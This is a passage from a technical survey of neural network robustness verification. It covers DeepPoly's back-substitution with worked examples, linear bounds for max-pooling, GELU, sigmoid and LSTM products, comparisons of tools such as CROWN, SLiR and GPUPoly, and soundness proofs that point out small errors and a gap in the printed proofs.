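|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both sloped planes prove y − q ≤ 1. They also enclose the same volume, because the volume under a plane depends only on its height at the center, which is 2.5 for both. No valid plane can be lower there, because the center is halfway between the corners (2, 1) and (0, 3), where the maximum is 2 and 3 respectively. But Ti-Lin's plane reaches 4 at one corner, while MaxLin's never exceeds 3, the largest value the pooling step can output.

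Ti-Lin and MaxLin also choose a different lower expression from DeepPoly. They use the input whose interval has the largest midpoint, while DeepPoly uses the input with the largest lower bound. If the inputs lie in [0, 10] and [1, 2], DeepPoly uses the second because its lower bound is 1, and Ti-Lin and MaxLin use the first because its midpoint is 5, compared with 1.5 for the second. Their expression is higher on average, but it guarantees only that the output is at least 0.

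In the 2022 experiments, Ti-Lin proved robustness for perturbations up to 43% larger than DeepPoly did on networks with max-pooling. This is the best case among the networks tested, and each result averages only ten random test images. The corresponding best case for MaxLin is 62%. A later version of Ti-Lin improved certified accuracy by up to 78.6% over existing tools in almost the same time as the fastest of them (Xiao et al., 2025, *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-Based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*). *CAPM* (Bai et al., 2025) reports that its own verifier for max-pooling networks reached 98% in a favorable setting where DeepPoly reached 73%.

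### General activation functions

DeepPoly's rule for S-shaped functions requires the function to always increase and to switch between convex and concave only at zero. GELU, which GPT and BERT use, meets neither condition. It multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. As x increases from large negative values, GELU first falls slightly below zero and then rises.

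*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends the choice between chord and tangent to GELU. GELU is convex between −√2 and √2, so a chord there lies above the curve and a tangent below it. Outside this range the function is concave, so the chord lies below the curve and the tangent above it. If an interval contains −√2 or √2, not every tangent is a valid bound, so the procedure first finds the points where a tangent would be valid.

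Researchers had to design a separate set of cases like this for each new function, and more recently they have had language models write such rules. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replace the cases with a single formula. Their method, SLiR, starts with any slope m and shifts the line up just far enough to clear the function f:

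b(m) = the maximum of f(x) − m·x over l ≤ x ≤ u

The upper line is then m·x + b(m). Taking the minimum instead gives the lower line. For a differentiable function, the maximum occurs at l, at u or at a point where f′(x) = m. For sigmoid, these points have a closed form, since σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)) = m means σ(x) = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m).

On [−1, 1], several slopes for sigmoid give these upper lines:

| Slope m | Shift b(m) | Resulting line |
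|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | the interval bound |
| 0.197 | 0.534 | DeepPoly's upper line |
| 0.236 | 0.505 | approximately Ti-Lin's upper line |
| 0.25 | 0.519 | the slope of sigmoid at zero |

Every row is a valid bound. Since the interval is centered on zero, the shift is the line's height at the midpoint, so the smallest shift gives the smallest area. SLiR starts from slopes that make the area small, then adjusts them by gradient descent to tighten the bound on the network's output. It needs no new soundness check at each step, because the shift makes the bound valid for any slope.

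SLiR uses the convex hull of the function's graph to rule out slopes that are never worth trying, like slopes outside [0, 1] for the lower line of a ReLU. The remaining range can be narrow. For the LogLog activation function, it is [0.0571, 0.1248] on an interval that Kern and colleagues use as an illustration.

GELU and several other functions have no closed form for the points where f′(x) = m. SLiR encloses each of these functions between two piecewise linear curves before the optimization begins, then computes the shifts from those curves. The enclosure requires only a bound on how steep the function is.

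Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN, a leading verifier that also optimizes its lines. The table shows how many of 100 images each tool proved robust on convolutional MNIST networks after optimization. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most that any verifier could prove robust.

| Activation | α-CROWN | SLiR | No counterexample found |
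|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Swish, x·σ(x) | 47 | 76 | 86 |
| Mish, x·tanh(ln(1 + e^x)) | 6 | 66 | 92 |
| LiSHT, x·tanh(x) | 9 | 86 | 95 |

The improvement is small for GELU, for which α-CROWN has a custom rule. It is much larger for functions like Mish, which α-CROWN breaks into elementary operations that it bounds one at a time. On fully connected networks with sigmoid or tanh, SLiR did almost no better than α-CROWN. Both tools verified 33 images with sigmoid, and with tanh SLiR verified 21 and α-CROWN 20. SLiR was also slower on most of the MNIST networks. For GELU, it took 5,794 seconds and α-CROWN took 3,488. Neither tool verified any images on the LiSHT network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs.

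Searching a family of sound bounds also works outside neural networks. *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (Gomber, Banerjee and Singh, 2026) applies this idea to ordinary programs, using polyhedra, octagons and a simpler domain called zones. Its search reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

### Products in recurrent networks

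Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) process sequences such as speech one step at a time. At each step they multiply a gate σ(x), whose value is between 0 and 1, by tanh(y), where x and y are now both inputs. The product depends on two neurons, so its bounds are planes of the form A·x + B·y + C, which DeepPoly's format allows.

Prover, a verifier by Ryou and colleagues, chooses each plane by linear programming. It samples points on the surface σ(x)·tanh(y) and minimizes the total vertical distance from the plane to these points. A plane that fits the samples may still cut through the surface elsewhere, so Prover checks for this and shifts the plane if necessary.

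*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead minimizes a combination of the volume between the two planes and the surface area of the enclosed solid. The volume equals the area of the input rectangle times the gap between the planes at the rectangle's center, so computing it requires no sampling.

Minimizing the volume means minimizing the gap at the center, which is the height of the upper plane minus the height of the lower one. Each plane has its own constraints, so the upper plane can be made as low as possible at the center and the lower plane as high as possible without coordinating them, although Lin and colleagues argue that minimizing the volume coordinates the two planes, which Prover chooses separately. Prover's distance objective would have the same goal if it used the whole surface instead of samples.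 The surface-area term is a more substantial change. It favors the flatter of two planes with the same height at the center, and MaxLin's plane is the flatter one in the max-pooling example.

The resulting tool, DeepPrism, verified considerably more MNIST inputs than Prover. At a perturbation of 0.012, with 32 hidden units per layer and each image split into four steps, the verified share rose from 45% to 83% for one-layer networks and from 25% to 59% for three-layer networks. On a dataset of spoken commands, the largest gain was only two percentage points.

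Prover and DeepPrism can also divide the input rectangle into smaller regions, compute planes for each, and combine the planes with weights found by gradient descent. The difference between the two tools then mostly disappears. Finer divisions help with larger perturbations but take longer. For a two-layer network at a perturbation of 0.020, going from 4 to 16 rectangles raised DeepPrism's verified share from 54% to 64% and its running time from 21.7 to 38.4 seconds.

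## Back-substitution step by step

For an affine assignment x_i ← v + Σ w_j·x_j, DeepPoly's transformer sets both symbolic bounds, L_i and U_i, to v + Σ w_j·x_j. It then computes the concrete bounds l_i and u_i by back-substitution.

### The rule for one neuron

To find l_i, Singh and colleagues start with b_1 = L_i and compute a sequence of expressions b_1, b_2, and so on. If the current expression is b_s(x) = v′ + Σ w′_j·x_j, the next one is:

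b_(s+1)(x) = v′ + Σ ( max(0, w′_j)·L_j(x) + min(0, w′_j)·U_j(x) )

At most one of the two terms for each neuron is nonzero, so each step replaces a neuron with its symbolic lower bound if its coefficient is positive and with its symbolic upper bound if its coefficient is negative. The sequence ends when the expression is a constant, which is l_i. The inputs need no separate rule because their symbolic bounds are already constants.

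The upper bound u_i comes from the mirror image, which starts with c_1 = U_i and swaps the two bounds:

c_(t+1)(x) = v′ + Σ ( max(0, w′_j)·U_j(x) + min(0, w′_j)·L_j(x) )

The lower and upper bound calculations start from the same expression but usually diverge at the first ReLU. For x8 = x5 − x6, the lower bound uses L_5 and U_6, which gives −0.5·x4 − 1. The upper bound uses U_5 and L_6, which gives 0.5·x3 + 1.

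### The running example, line by line

The first affine neurons, x3 and x4, take a single step, which gives [−2, 2] for both.

For x7 and x8, the substitution first uses the ReLU bounds, 0 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 and 0 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1, and then the expressions for x3 and x4:

| Bound | In terms of x5, x6 | In terms of x3, x4 | In terms of x1, x2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x7, lower | x5 + x6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
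| x7, upper | x5 + x6 | 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| x8, lower | x5 − x6 | −0.5·x4 − 1 | −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1 | −2 |
| x8, upper | x5 − x6 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 |

So x7 lies in [0, 3] and x8 in [−2, 2]. Interval analysis gave x7 an upper bound of 4. The bound drops to 3 because, in the last replacement, x3 contributes 0.5·x2 and x4 contributes −0.5·x2, which cancel. Nothing cancels for x8, and its interval is the same as in interval analysis.

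With x9 = x7 and 0 ≤ x10 ≤ 0.5·x8 + 1 from the ReLU rule, the bounds on the outputs develop as follows:

| In terms of | x11, lower | x11, upper | x12, lower | x12, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x9, x10 | x9 + x10 + 1 | x9 + x10 + 1 | x10 | x10 |
| x7, x8 | x7 + 1 | x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2 | 0 | 0.5·x8 + 1 |
| x5, x6 | x5 + x6 + 1 | 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 | 0 | 0.5·x5 − 0.5·x6 + 1 |
| x3, x4 | 1 | 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4 | 0 | 0.25·x3 + 1.5 |
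| x1, x2 | 1 | x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 | 0 | 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 1.5 |
| Result | 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 2 |

The analysis therefore puts x11 in [1, 5.5] and x12 in [0, 2]. The true maximum of x11 is 5, and interval analysis gave 7.

### The difference of the outputs

Subtracting these intervals still gives a lower bound of only −1 for x11 − x12, as in interval analysis. To prove the property, Singh and colleagues add one more affine neuron, x13 ← x11 − x12, and back-substitute from there:

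| In terms of | x13, lower | x13, upper |
|---|---|---|
| x11, x12 | x11 − x12 | x11 − x12 |
| x9, x10 | x9 + 1 | x9 + 1 |
| x7, x8 | x7 + 1 | x7 + 1 |
| x5, x6 | x5 + x6 + 1 | x5 + x6 + 1 |
| x3, x4 | 1 | 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 3 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | x1 + 3 |
| Result | 1 | 4 |

The first replacement turns x11 − x12 into (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10, and x10 cancels, leaving x9 + 1. The resulting bounds on x13 are [1, 4]. Because the lower bound is positive, x11 > x12 for every input in the region, which proves the property.

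The difference has to be a single expression so that x10 cancels before the analysis relaxes it. Separate symbolic bounds on the outputs, x11 ≥ 1 and x12 ≤ 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 1.5 in terms of the inputs, are not enough. Subtracting them gives x11 − x12 ≥ −0.25·x1 − 0.25·x2 − 0.5, which falls to −1 at the input (1, 1). Here x10 can't cancel because the analysis has already replaced it with its lower bound when bounding x11 and its upper bound when bounding x12.

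For a classifier with r classes, the analysis forms r − 1 differences, one for each class other than the expected one, so an MNIST classifier needs nine. The proof succeeds if all the differences have positive lower bounds.

A program can also subtract the rows of the last weight matrix in advance, as Salman and colleagues do. In the running example, the rows for x11 and x12 are (1, 1) and (0, 1), with constants 1 and 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives the row (1, 0) with constant 1, which represents x9 + 1.

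The same method works for any linear inequality on the outputs. In the aircraft example, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500, so the analysis would add a neuron for 1,500 minus that score and check that its lower bound is positive.

### Whole layers at once

Programs usually back-substitute for a whole layer at once. They store the current lower bounds as M·x + m, where x lists the neurons of the layer that the substitution has reached. Each row of the matrix M holds the coefficients for one neuron being bounded, and m holds the constants. Let y be the previous layer, and let the symbolic bounds of x be:

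A·y + a ≤ x ≤ B·y + b

Split M into M⁺, which keeps the positive entries and sets the rest to zero, and M⁻, which does the same for the negative entries. One step of back-substitution is then:

M·x + m ≥ (M⁺·A + M⁻·B)·y + M⁺·a + M⁻·b + m

For upper bounds, the procedure swaps A with B and a with b. Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues write it in this form in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2025).

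For an affine layer, A and B are both the weight matrix W, so the new coefficients are M·W. For a ReLU layer, A and B are diagonal, because each ReLU has one input. In the running example, the lower bounds for x7 and x8 start with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ReLU layer has A = 0, a = 0, B = 0.5 times the identity matrix, and b = (1, 1). The only nonzero entry of M⁻ is −1, so the new rows are (0, 0) and (0, −0.5), with constants 0 and −1. These are the bounds 0 and −0.5·x4 − 1 from the table above.

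For a network with n affine layers of at most N neurons each, the analysis requires on the order of n²·N³ operations because it runs a separate back-substitution pass through the earlier layers for each affine layer.

Convolutional layers need less work because each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, which presents a DeepPoly program called GPUPoly, shows how this window grows during back-substitution. If a window is W neurons wide and the preceding convolution has filter width f and stride s, the new width is (W − 1)·s + f. In the paper's example, one neuron depends on a 3 × 3 window in the layer before it and a 4 × 4 window in the layer before that. GPUPoly stores only the coefficients inside these windows and multiplies them as small dense matrices.

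### The last step, at the inputs

Once an expression mentions only inputs, the program has to find its smallest value over the input region. Suppose the expression is w·x + v, where w is the list of coefficients. If the region is a box with lower corner l and upper corner u, the smallest value is:

w⁺·l + w⁻·u + v

This is the same choice by sign as in every earlier step. Other regions need a different formula. An ℓp ball contains every input within distance ε of a central input x0, where the distance is the p-norm of x − x0. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, give the smallest value over such a ball as:

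w·x0 + v − ε·‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, which limits how much a change d in the input can change the weighted sum: |w·d| ≤ ‖w‖_q·‖d‖_p. Some change of length ε lowers the sum by the full ε‖w‖_q, so the formula gives the exact minimum of a linear expression. The formula for the maximum has a plus sign in front of ε.

Take x3 = x1 + x2, with coefficients (1, 1), and let the ball have center (0, 0) and ε = 1:

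| Region | p | q | ‖w‖_q | Largest x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input changes by at most 1 | ∞ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Euclidean distance at most 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Changes add up to at most 1 | 1 | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

The first region is the box from the running example. Enclosing either of the other two in a box would raise the bound back to 2.

An extra affine layer can express inputs that change together. Suppose both pixels in the running example change by the same amount t in [−1, 1]. We make t the only input and define the affine neurons x1 = t and x2 = t. Substituting one step further, back to t, then gives x4 = t − t = 0, whereas the box gives [−2, 2].

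Le and colleagues use this idea for a network that reconstructs an image from a radio signal. An error in channel estimation rotates all the received symbols by the same angle, so they represent the rotation with two input coordinates instead of two separate intervals for every symbol. On their large model, this lowered the median bound on the reconstruction error from 0.46 to 0.27.

### The order of substitution

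In a strictly layered network, the expression at each step mentions neurons from only one layer, so replacing them all at once is the same as replacing them one by one. A skip connection passes a value around one or more layers, so an expression can mention neurons from different layers. Singh and colleagues state that their methods work unchanged on more general network shapes. The bounds remain sound with skip connections, but the published formula can lose precision because it replaces every neuron in the expression at each step.

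To see this, add a neuron x9 − x7 to the running example. Its value is always 0, because x9 equals x7. If the analysis replaces the latest neuron first, x9 − x7 becomes x7 − x7, which is 0. The printed formula replaces both at once, and its lower bound develops like this:

1. x9 − x7
2. x7 − x5 − x6
3. x5 + x6 − 0.5·x3 − 0.5·x4 − 2
4. −x1 − 2
5. −3

The second line replaces x9 with x7 but also replaces the original x7 with x5 + x6. The two copies of x7 stay one substitution step apart, so they never cancel. The upper bound is 3 for the same reason. Subtracting the interval of x7 from that of x9, both [0, 3], also gives [−3, 3].

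Residual networks have many skip connections. In each block, the signal splits into two branches, whose outputs are added at the end. GPUPoly substitutes back through each branch separately until it reaches the layer where they split. It then adds the two sets of coefficients before substituting further back, so terms from different branches can cancel.

ConstraintFlow, a language for describing verification methods (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024), makes the order of substitution explicit. Its description of DeepPoly is 13 lines long. The back-substitution command takes a stopping condition, a replacement rule and a priority for each neuron. At each step it replaces the neuron with the highest priority. For DeepPoly the priority is the layer number, so it replaces neurons in the latest layer first.

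Back-substitution could instead follow one neuron all the way back before starting on the next. Singh, Sarita and colleagues note that this depth-first order allows more parallel computation but gives less precise bounds than going layer by layer. For x11 = x9 + x10 + 1, the routes through x9 and x10 reach x6 with coefficients of 1 and −0.5. The layer-by-layer analysis adds the coefficients to get 0.5 and relaxes x6 once. Depth-first substitution relaxes x6 separately on each route, which raises the upper bound on x11 from 5.5 to 6.

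ConstraintFlow describes a method but doesn't run it on a network. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) present Neuton, a compiler that turns these descriptions into matrix code. Writing that code by hand invites mistakes. For example, a list of n coefficients can be multiplied into an n × n table by row or by column without an error message, but only one of the two matches the description. The compiler also makes new variants easier to test. One of them, SkipPoly, matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 test networks and was at least as fast on half of them.

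### Stopping at an earlier layer

Back-substitution doesn't have to reach the inputs. A program can stop at any layer and insert the concrete bounds stored there, and Singh and colleagues suggest this as a way to trade precision for speed. They also suggest doing the full substitution for only some of the neurons. The table shows what stopping early does in the running example:

| Stop at | x11, upper | x13, lower | x13, upper |
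|---|---|---|---|
| x11, x12 | not applicable | −1 | 5.5 |
| x9, x10 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| x7, x8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| x5, x6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| x3, x4 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| x1, x2 | 5.5 | 1 | 4 |

One step is enough to prove the property, because x10 cancels, leaving x9 + 1. The upper bound on x11 improves only in the last step.

Substituting back another layer can also loosen a bound. The upper bound on x13 rises from 4 to 5 when the substitution moves from x7 to x5 and x6, because the stored bound x7 ≤ 3 already accounts for the cancellation of x2, but the separate intervals for x5 and x6 do not. Some programs, including GPUPoly, therefore calculate a bound at every layer on the way back and keep the tightest one.

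### Summarizing blocks of layers

Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, shorten back-substitution by dividing the network into blocks. Their program, BBPoly, stores bounds on the neurons at the end of each block in terms of those at its start. Later substitutions use these bounds to go from the end of the block to its start in one step.

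In the running example, the first block runs from the inputs to x7 and x8. With DeepPoly's choice of slopes, the upper bounds in its summary are x7 ≤ x1 + 2 and x8 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. The substitution for x11 reaches x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2 and then jumps to the inputs:

(x1 + 2) + 0.5·(0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1) + 2 = 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 4.5

This is at most 6, compared with 5.5 for layer-by-layer substitution. The summary has already relaxed x6 separately for x7 and x8, so the two coefficients can no longer combine. Zhong and colleagues also get [1, 6] for x11, although they use slope 1 instead of DeepPoly's 0 for the lower bounds of x5 and x6.

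BBPoly can also stop after a fixed number of steps, counting a jump over a block as one step. Zhong and colleagues report that the CPU version of DeepPoly took around 40 hours to analyze one image on ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network. BBPoly took less than about an hour per image on networks with up to a million neurons.

### Detecting stable ReLUs during substitution

Some substitutions can stop early without losing precision in the final result. Once a partial substitution shows that a ReLU's input cannot change sign, the ReLU's symbolic bounds are exact, and a tighter input interval would not change them.

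In the running example, interval arithmetic gives x7 the range [0, 4]. This is enough to set x9 = x7, so the program can skip back-substitution for x7. It then stores an upper bound of 4 instead of 3, but the full substitutions for x11 and x13 still give 5.5 and 4, because they use the expression for x7, not its interval. The looser interval could affect the result only if a program also substitutes intervals partway through and one of those substitutions gives the best bound.

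GPUPoly starts with an interval analysis, then back-substitutes only for the ReLU inputs whose sign is still undecided. It regularly recalculates their bounds during back-substitution and removes an input's row from the matrix as soon as that input's sign is settled.

Kouvaros and colleagues use a stronger test. Before back-substitution, their program uses forward symbolic substitution to bound every neuron directly in terms of the inputs, which takes less computation but is usually less precise. During back-substitution, it inserts these bounds into the current expressions to check whether they determine any more signs.

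The test costs time too, especially when the network has many inputs. The program therefore first uses plain intervals to estimate how many rows the test would remove, and runs it only if the expected saving exceeds the cost. The effect on running time depended on the size of the perturbation:

| Network | Perturbation | Size | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyYOLO | brightness | 10⁻⁴ | −51% |
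| ResNet18 | brightness | 10⁻⁵ | −39% |
| ResNet34 | brightness | 10⁻⁵ | −35% |
| ResNet34 | brightness | 10⁻² | −1% |
| 8-layer convolutional network | smooth variation in lighting | 10⁻² | +18% |

Large perturbations leave more ReLUs unstable, so the test finds fewer rows to remove. Without the estimate, the program was 1% slower than ordinary back-substitution on ResNet34 with a perturbation of 10⁻⁵.

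### CROWN and Fast-Lin

Other researchers developed the same substitution at about the same time without abstract interpretation. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which bounds ReLU networks layer by layer with matrix products. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) generalized Fast-Lin to CROWN, which appeared about two months before DeepPoly. CROWN computes bounds for inputs in an ℓp ball and also handles sigmoid, tanh and arctan activations.

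Salman and colleagues describe Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly as the same procedure. The methods differ in how they choose the two lines that bound each activation. Fast-Lin requires the lines to be parallel, while CROWN and DeepPoly do not.

On the running example, Fast-Lin uses the same lines as the zonotope analysis and proves the property with the same reduced margin of 0.25.

According to the GPUPoly paper, the full version of CROWN is as precise as DeepPoly. Le and colleagues treat DeepPoly as a special case of α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN that optimizes the slopes. α-CROWN performs DeepPoly's back-substitution when it runs no optimization steps and a fixed rule sets every lower slope to 0 or 1.

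## Why the bounds are sound

On the running example, the analysis computes a lower bound of 1 for x13, which implies that x11 > x12 for every input in the region. The bound is sound only if no input in the region can make x13 smaller than 1. Singh and colleagues prove this kind of guarantee for each transformer, and induction extends it to the whole network. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so a program must also account for rounding errors.

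Some of the printed proofs contain small errors, and the proof for the sigmoid and tanh intervals has a real gap. The theorems are still true, and filling the gap takes only a few lines.

### Two obligations for each transformer

Suppose the analysis has processed x1 to x_(i−1) and has the abstract element a. The next assignment computes x_i = f(x), where x is the list of earlier values. The transformer adds L_i, U_i, l_i and u_i, which gives a new element a′. It has to meet two obligations:

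- Soundness: for every list x in γ(a), the longer list with f(x) appended belongs to γ(a′).
- Domain invariant: every list in γ(a′) lies inside the box of concrete bounds.

In symbols, with T_f(γ(a)) for the set of all the longer lists:

T_f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(a′)

γ(a′) ⊆ [l_1, u_1] × … × [l_i, u_i]

Soundness covers every list in γ(a), including lists that no input produces. This is more than a proof about the network strictly needs.

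DeepPoly's transformers never change the bounds on earlier neurons. A list therefore belongs to γ(a′) exactly when its first i − 1 numbers belong to γ(a) and its last number lies between L_i(x) and U_i(x). If the invariant already holds for a, both obligations reduce to one chain of inequalities, which must hold for every x in γ(a):

l_i ≤ L_i(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U_i(x) ≤ u_i

The two inequalities next to f(x) express soundness. The two at the ends express the invariant, because x_i can take any value from L_i(x) to U_i(x).

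On the input (1, −0.5), for example, the network computes x3 = 0.5 and x4 = 1.5, and later x8 = −1. For the three unstable ReLUs, the chain looks like this:

| Neuron | l_i | L_i(x) | f(x) | U_i(x) | u_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| x6 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| x10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

### From one neuron to the whole network

The induction proves that two statements hold after each assignment. First, for every input in the region, the list of values the network has computed so far belongs to γ(a). Second, γ(a) lies inside the box of concrete bounds.

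At the start, the abstract element a describes only the inputs, whose symbolic and concrete bounds are the same constants. If the input region is a box, γ(a) is exactly that region and both statements hold. Suppose they hold before some assignment. The network's next value is f(x) for a list x in γ(a). Because the transformer is sound, the list extended with f(x) belongs to γ(a′). The transformer also preserves the invariant, so both statements hold for a′.

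After the last assignment, every value the network computes therefore lies between its concrete bounds. In the running example, l_13 = 1, so x13 is at least 1 on every input. The argument works for any number of neurons, and it does not depend on layers, so it also covers networks with skip connections.

The induction needs both statements because the soundness proof for an activation transformer relies on the invariant from the previous step. The transformer chooses its lines from the interval of its input neuron, and those lines are valid only inside that interval. Singh and colleagues call the invariant essential for efficient transformers. Without it, a ReLU transformer would have to compute the range of its input over γ(a).

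If the input region is a ball instead of a box, the definition of γ must also require the inputs to lie in the ball. Otherwise the invariant can fail. For example, with x3 = x1 + x2 and the Euclidean ball of radius 1, the analysis stores an upper bound of about 1.41 for x3, but the constant bounds −1 and 1 on each input allow x3 = 2. The only other change to the proofs below is that back-substitution must end with the smallest or largest value over the ball instead of the box.

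### ReLU

Let x_j be the input of the ReLU. The invariant for a gives l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j for every list in γ(a).

The transformer is exact, and therefore sound, in the two stable cases. If u_j ≤ 0, then x_j is never positive, so the output and all its bounds are 0. If l_j ≥ 0, the output equals x_j, and the chain becomes l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j.

For an unstable ReLU, soundness requires the following inequalities for any λ from 0 to 1:

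λ·x_j ≤ max(0, x_j) ≤ u_j·(x_j − l_j)/(u_j − l_j)

Singh and colleagues prove them by looking at the sign of x_j:

- If x_j < 0, the middle term is 0. On the left, λ·x_j is at most 0. On the right, u_j and u_j − l_j are positive and x_j − l_j is not negative, so the fraction is at least 0.
- If x_j ≥ 0, the middle term is x_j. On the left, λ·x_j ≤ x_j because λ ≤ 1. Multiplying the right-hand inequality by u_j − l_j gives x_j·(u_j − l_j) ≤ u_j·(x_j − l_j). Subtracting x_j·u_j from both sides leaves −x_j·l_j ≤ −u_j·l_j. Since −l_j is positive, this says that x_j ≤ u_j, which is true.

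The printed proof has λ·x_j < 0 in the first case. This is false for λ = 0, but the lemma needs only λ·x_j ≤ 0.

The ReLU's upper line depends on the input's interval. For an input in [−2, 2], the line is 0.5·x_j + 1. At x_j = 3, this line gives 2.5, but the ReLU outputs 3. If γ(a) violated the invariant by containing a list with x_j = 3, the transformer would be unsound.

The stored interval [λ·l_j, u_j] satisfies the invariant. The lower line λ·x_j is at least λ·l_j, since x_j ≥ l_j and λ is not negative. The upper line rises with x_j and reaches u_j at x_j = u_j, so it never exceeds u_j.

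The soundness proof doesn't use the area rule, so a program can choose any λ between 0 and 1 for each neuron, as optimizing verifiers do, without needing a new proof.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Let g be sigmoid or tanh. As before, s is the slope of the chord of g between l_j and u_j, and t is the smaller of g'(l_j) and g'(u_j). If l_j = u_j, the output is the constant g(l_j) and there is nothing to prove, so assume l_j < u_j.

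The lower line passes through the left end of the curve. When l_j > 0, it is the chord. Write θ = (x_j − l_j)/(u_j − l_j), so that θ goes from 0 to 1 as x_j goes from l_j to u_j. Since g is concave on positive inputs:

L_i(x) = (1 − θ)·g(l_j) + θ·g(u_j) ≤ g((1 − θ)·l_j + θ·u_j) = g(x_j)

When l_j ≤ 0, the lower line has slope t. The derivative g′ increases up to zero and decreases after it, so its smallest value on an interval occurs at one of the ends. This smallest value is t. The rise of the curve from l_j to x_j is the integral of g′, which gives:

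g(x_j) = g(l_j) + ∫ g′(ξ) dξ ≥ g(l_j) + t·(x_j − l_j) = L_i(x)

where ξ runs from l_j to x_j.

Singh and colleagues leave the proof for the upper line to the reader, as analogous. The upper line passes through the right end of the curve. When u_j ≤ 0, the line is the chord, which lies above the curve because g is convex on the interval. Otherwise the line has slope t, and the curve rises by at least t·(u_j − x_j) between x_j and u_j. Therefore g(x_j) ≤ g(u_j) − t·(u_j − x_j), where the right-hand side is the upper line.

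The printed proof also reverses the condition on the second derivative, giving g″ ≥ 0 exactly when x ≥ 0, although the rule requires g″ ≥ 0 for x ≤ 0. The rest of the proof uses the correct shape, convex to the left of zero and concave to the right.

### The gap in the printed proof for sigmoid and tanh

To preserve the invariant, the transformer stores l_i = g(l_j) and u_i = g(u_j). The printed proof derives l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j from the constraints on earlier neurons. Since g is increasing and x_i = g(x_j), it follows that g(l_j) ≤ x_i ≤ g(u_j).

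But a list in γ(a′) only has to satisfy L_i(x) ≤ x_i ≤ U_i(x), so x_i can differ from g(x_j). For sigmoid on [−1, 1], the lines at x_j = 0 allow every x_i from 0.466 to 0.534, but the printed argument covers only x_i = g(0) = 0.5.

To repair the proof, look at the lines instead of the curve. Let m be the slope of the lower line and m′ the slope of the upper line:

L_i(x) = g(l_j) + m·(x_j − l_j)

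U_i(x) = g(u_j) − m′·(u_j − x_j)

Each slope is either s or t, and both are positive because g is increasing and its derivative is positive everywhere. By the invariant for a, l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j, so x_j − l_j and u_j − x_j are nonnegative. Hence L_i(x) ≥ g(l_j) and U_i(x) ≤ g(u_j). Any x_i between the two lines therefore lies between g(l_j) and g(u_j), as the invariant requires.

The repair depends on where the lines meet the curve. Ti-Lin's tighter upper line for sigmoid on [−1, 1] meets the curve at x_j = −1 and is about 0.236·x_j + 0.505. At x_j = 1 the line reaches 0.741 but g(1) is 0.731, so the interval [g(l_j), g(u_j)] would violate the invariant. A program would have to store 0.741 as the upper bound. The printed argument doesn't use the lines, so it would appear to prove the invariant here too, even though the invariant is false.

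### Max-pooling

Let x_i be the maximum of several inputs. Suppose first that one input x_k has a lower bound above the upper bounds of all the others. For every list in γ(a) and every other input x_j, the invariant gives x_j ≤ u_j < l_k ≤ x_k. So the maximum is always x_k, and the transformer is exact.

Otherwise the transformer chooses the input x_k with the largest lower bound, and the chain is:

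l_k ≤ x_k ≤ max x_j ≤ max u_j

Here the lower expression is x_k, and the upper expression and the upper concrete bound are both max u_j. The printed proof of the invariant ends with l_i ≤ x_k ≤ u_i, which bounds the input x_k instead of the output x_i. The required bounds on x_i follow from x_k ≤ x_i ≤ max u_j, which holds for every list in γ(a′).

The chain holds for any choice of x_k, as long as the transformer stores the lower bound of that same input as l_i.

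### Affine neurons and back-substitution

For an affine neuron, L_i and U_i both equal f, so soundness is immediate. The transformer is also exact, meaning that γ(a′) contains each list from γ(a) with the correct value appended, and nothing else.

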